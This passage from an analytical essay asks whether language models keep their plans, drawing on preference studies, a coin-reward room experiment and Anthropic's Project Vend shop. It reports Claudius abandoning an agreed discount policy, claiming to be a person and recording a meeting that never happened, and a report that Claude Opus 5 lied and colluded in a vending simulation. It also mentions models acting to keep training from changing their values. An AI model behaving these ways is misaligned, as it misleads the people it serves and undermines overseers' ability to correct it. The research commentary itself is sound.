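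Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, reached a less favourable result with seven open models. They asked each model to compare every pair among 50 jokes, 50 people in a moral dilemma, 50 cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. In the dilemma, a runaway car must kill one of two people. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete. Chawla and colleagues found that in nearly all cases, random noise around a single ranking couldn't explain the pattern, even when they kept the wording and order of the options fixed.

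A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking. Predicting DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices in the dilemma took the equivalent of almost five rankings, while one was enough for Gemma 4 31B. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains many perspectives from the people whose writing and ratings went into its training. But OLMo 3 7B's choices about city populations also took almost five rankings to predict, even though only one ranking is correct. So a mixture can reflect uncertain knowledge as well as conflicting values.

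If a model draws one of two rankings at random for each answer, and the rankings disagree about a pair of options, it will drop its plan for that pair half the time. This is closer to dynamic inconsistency than ordinary noise is, because each choice follows a definite ranking. But each ranking is as likely to be drawn when the model plans as when it acts. A trader therefore couldn't predict when the model's preference would change, and the model would have no reason to expect its later self to favor either option.

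### Coins for reading criticism

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked commercial models about general principles in 23 areas, then asked them to choose in specific scenarios. On average, the probability of choosing by the stated principle changed by 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, where 1 is the largest possible change. Some of this change is reasonable, since someone can accept sacrificing one person to save five but hesitate to do it to save two.

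Gu and colleagues recommend a new session for every prompt when using the models' web pages, because a model with its previous answers in context often adjusts new ones to match. This suggests that a language model may be more likely to keep a plan if the plan is still in its context.

*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) added costs and rewards. The researchers asked three Claude models what they would most like to discuss, then placed each one in a virtual environment with four rooms of letters. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics, such as consciousness, and the other three had coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model. In some sessions the model could explore freely. In others, the rules changed after four letters. Either entering the favourite room cost 20 coins and entering the criticism room cost 2, or entering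 the favourite room earned 2 coins and entering the criticism room earned 20. The table shows the average number of letters each model read in those two rooms.

| Model | Free exploration: favourite, criticism | With costs: favourite, criticism | With rewards: favourite, criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.6, 2.0 | 6.0, 4.0 | 3.6, 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.8, 2.3 | 3.8, 3.6 | 2.5, 4.6 |
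| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 2.6, 2.4 | 3.3, 2.8 | 2.3, 5.8 |

Opus 4 read most in its favourite room in all three conditions. Sonnet 4 had the strongest initial preference, but rewards reversed it. Sonnet 3.7 showed little preference until the rewards began, and then mostly collected coins.

Switching rooms for 20 coins isn't dynamic inconsistency, because the coins change what each room offers. People who would rather read novels than do accounts still do accounts for pay. But the coins had no stated use, so it is unclear what a model gained by collecting them. Tagliabue and Dung also found that the models often misunderstood the rules and, for example, paid again to enter a room they were already in.

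The records of individual sessions give more direct evidence about plans. In one, Opus 4 wrote that it needed to resist the temptation to gather coins, and stopped visiting rooms. It later entered one, read nothing and returned to the hallway for the rest of the session. Nothing enforced the decision, so it was closer to resolve than to binding. Sonnet 4 sometimes announced that it would go to a different room, then kept reading where it was. Tagliabue and Dung can't say whether the model or the design of the environment was responsible.

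### Asking the same question twice

None of these studies records in advance which option a model prefers and then gives it the same choice when the time comes. None offers a model a series of trades to see whether it ends up back where it started with less money. Such experiments seem to be very rare, so there is little direct evidence on whether language models are naive, sophisticated or resolute.

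*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) comes closer. It adapts the experiments in which children could eat one marshmallow immediately or wait for a larger reward, and tracks minute by minute whether models keep waiting. Repeating the choice can show when an agent gives in. To show dynamic inconsistency, the experimenter would also need to know whether the agent planned to wait to the end and whether it learned anything along the way.

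Experimenters can run a test on language models that they can't run on people. They can save the conversation in which a model made its plan, let the model continue until it departs from the plan, and then return to the saved conversation, describe the later situation exactly, and ask whether the model still wants the plan carried out. Repeating both stages many times would show how much of the difference between the model's answer and its later choice is random.

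### The discounts that came back

Anthropic's *Project Vend* is a less controlled example. Anthropic and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in early 2025. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, asked Andon Labs staff to restock, and dealt with customers over Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

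Customers soon talked Claudius into giving them discount codes. It also let many people reduce their prices afterwards and gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff 25 percent off when they made up "99% of your customers". The discount therefore took a quarter off nearly every sale. Claudius agreed that this was an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would simplify its prices and end the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

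The shop lost money overall, and the discounts were only part of the loss. The steepest fall in its value came when Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. Claudius also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online. It kept charging $3 for a Coke Zero even after a customer pointed out that employees could take one free from the refrigerator next to the shop.

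### Weights, memory or judgment

A shift in value weights could explain why the discounts returned. Suppose a discount scores −2 for profit and 3 for pleasing the customer. While Claudius is discussing its pricing, it gives profit a weight of 0.7 and pleasing the customer a weight of 0.3, so a discount is worth −0.5 and it decides to stop offering them. When a customer asks for one, the weights are reversed and the discount is worth 1.5, so it gives one.

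Claudius may also have forgotten its decision. The shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once, so it relied on note-taking tools, and Anthropic describes learning and memory as substantial challenges. The notes weren't always reliable. After Claudius claimed to be a person in a blue blazer, its notes described a meeting with Anthropic's security team that had never happened.

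A third possibility is poor judgment. Claudius might have remembered its plan and still cared about profit, but failed to see that another discount code would harm the business. Two tests could help distinguish these explanations.

| Explanation | If Claudius sees its plan when a customer asks | If the planning Claudius sees the customer's request |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting weights | Gives the discount | Wants it refused |
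| Lost memory | Refuses the discount | Wants it refused |
| Poor judgment | Gives the discount | May approve it |

Anthropic describes neither test, so the evidence is indirect. Poor judgment best explains the losses as a whole, because Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, rather than planning to sell them at a profit and later abandoning the plan.

The discounts are different, because Claudius had heard the argument against them and agreed. Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made Claudius too willing to do what people asked. That would explain why it promised to end discounts when an employee criticised them, then gave them to other employees who asked. If so, its weights shifted with whoever it was talking to, as the shopper's shift at the sight of sweets. But Claudius may never have had a settled view about discounts that a later self could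 overturn. In either case, lost memory could have made it easier to break the promise.

Claudius behaved like a naive chooser, since it announced a policy and took no reported steps to protect it. Telling customers about the policy was a weak safeguard, because they gained when Claudius broke it.

### A manager for the shopkeeper

In the second instalment of *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It gave Claudius customer-tracking software, a reminder tool, and an inventory that always displayed what Claudius had paid for each item. It also now prompted Claudius to check prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. Claudius also had a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, which set targets and had to approve financial decisions.

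The business improved, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes. The checks raised prices and lengthened the promised delivery times, but made both more realistic. Because the model, tools and instructions all changed too, the results don't show how much each change contributed.

The manager was less useful. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80 percent and free items by half. But it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. A full refund gives up as much revenue as four 25 percent discounts, so 20 extra refunds would cancel the saving from cutting 100 such discounts to 20, if all the items had the same price.

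Forgetting can't easily explain this leniency, because each request went to a manager whose job was to examine it. The manager ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic thinks the two shared many weaknesses. Binding an agent works poorly if the enforcer has the same inclinations as that agent. The Russian nobleman chose his wife as the enforcer because she wouldn't share his later values.

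Most of the added procedures were not binding. Checking a supplier's price gave Claudius information but left it free to sell at a loss, so the checks mainly corrected its judgment. The inventory and reminders helped its memory. The approval requirement did restrict its options, as did the lack of a payment tool, which meant a human had to handle purchases. But people at Anthropic and Andon Labs imposed these restrictions. To bind itself, Claudius would have had to arrange such a restriction itself, for example by asking Andon Labs to disable discount codes at the checkout for a month. Neither report describes anything like this.

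The shop therefore doesn't support the prediction that agents with shifting weights will bind their later selves. It is only weak evidence against the prediction, because a naive agent, which doesn't foresee that its weights will shift, wouldn't try to bind itself. Some models have acted to keep training from changing their current values, which is closer to what the prediction describes.

### Exploitation without a money pump

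Customers exploited the agent, but in simpler ways than a money pump. They asked for discounts and got them. During the second phase, some tried to buy gold bars below the market price, which they could have resold at a profit. During a vote on the manager's name, one customer convinced Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole part of the company had backed a particular name. The customer then suggested changing it to "Big Mihir", after a colleague. Claudius confused naming the manager with choosing one and announced that Mihir had been elected to run the business. Nobody reported repeatedly selling Claudius something and buying it back. Better prompts reduced the unwise discounts, but Anthropic adds that its staff had also grown tired of asking for them.

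Journalists at the Wall Street Journal did better than earlier customers when Anthropic let them try the set-ups from both phases in their newsroom. They talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its inventory, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). These losses don't require the agent's weights to change between sales. An agent that always gives too much weight to pleasing people will lose its stock even if its decisions are consistent over time.

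Forgetting is easier to identify in later trials. A Gemini agent called Mona has run a café in Stockholm since April 2026. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thinks Mona forgot earlier orders once they were no longer in the text the model could process.

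Another agent, Luna, runs a shop in San Francisco using Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stan (2026) describes in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* how Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna gave warnings and arranged training for months but went no further. Andon Labs then told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed and carried out the recommendation.

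The policy had an effect once Luna found it, which suggests a memory problem. But Andon Labs' question may also have suggested the answer, so this isn't a clean version of the first test in the table. Stored notes are also not always enough. *Memory Isn't Learning* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes writing software with Claude, which read a stored memory at the start of every conversation. Claude saved a note after each failure and then repeated the mistake, in one case five times.

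Newer models may have different weaknesses from the shopkeeper that couldn't refuse a discount. Andon Labs also runs a simulated vending business, and LampLighter (2026), in *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine*, relays a TechCrunch report that Claude Opus 5 lied and colluded in it to make money. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of the simulation, GPT-6 Astra finished the year with an average of $15,515 and Opus 5 with $11,182. The benchmark tests whether models can stay coherent for that long, but it scores only the final balance, so a model could do well while abandoning many of its plans.
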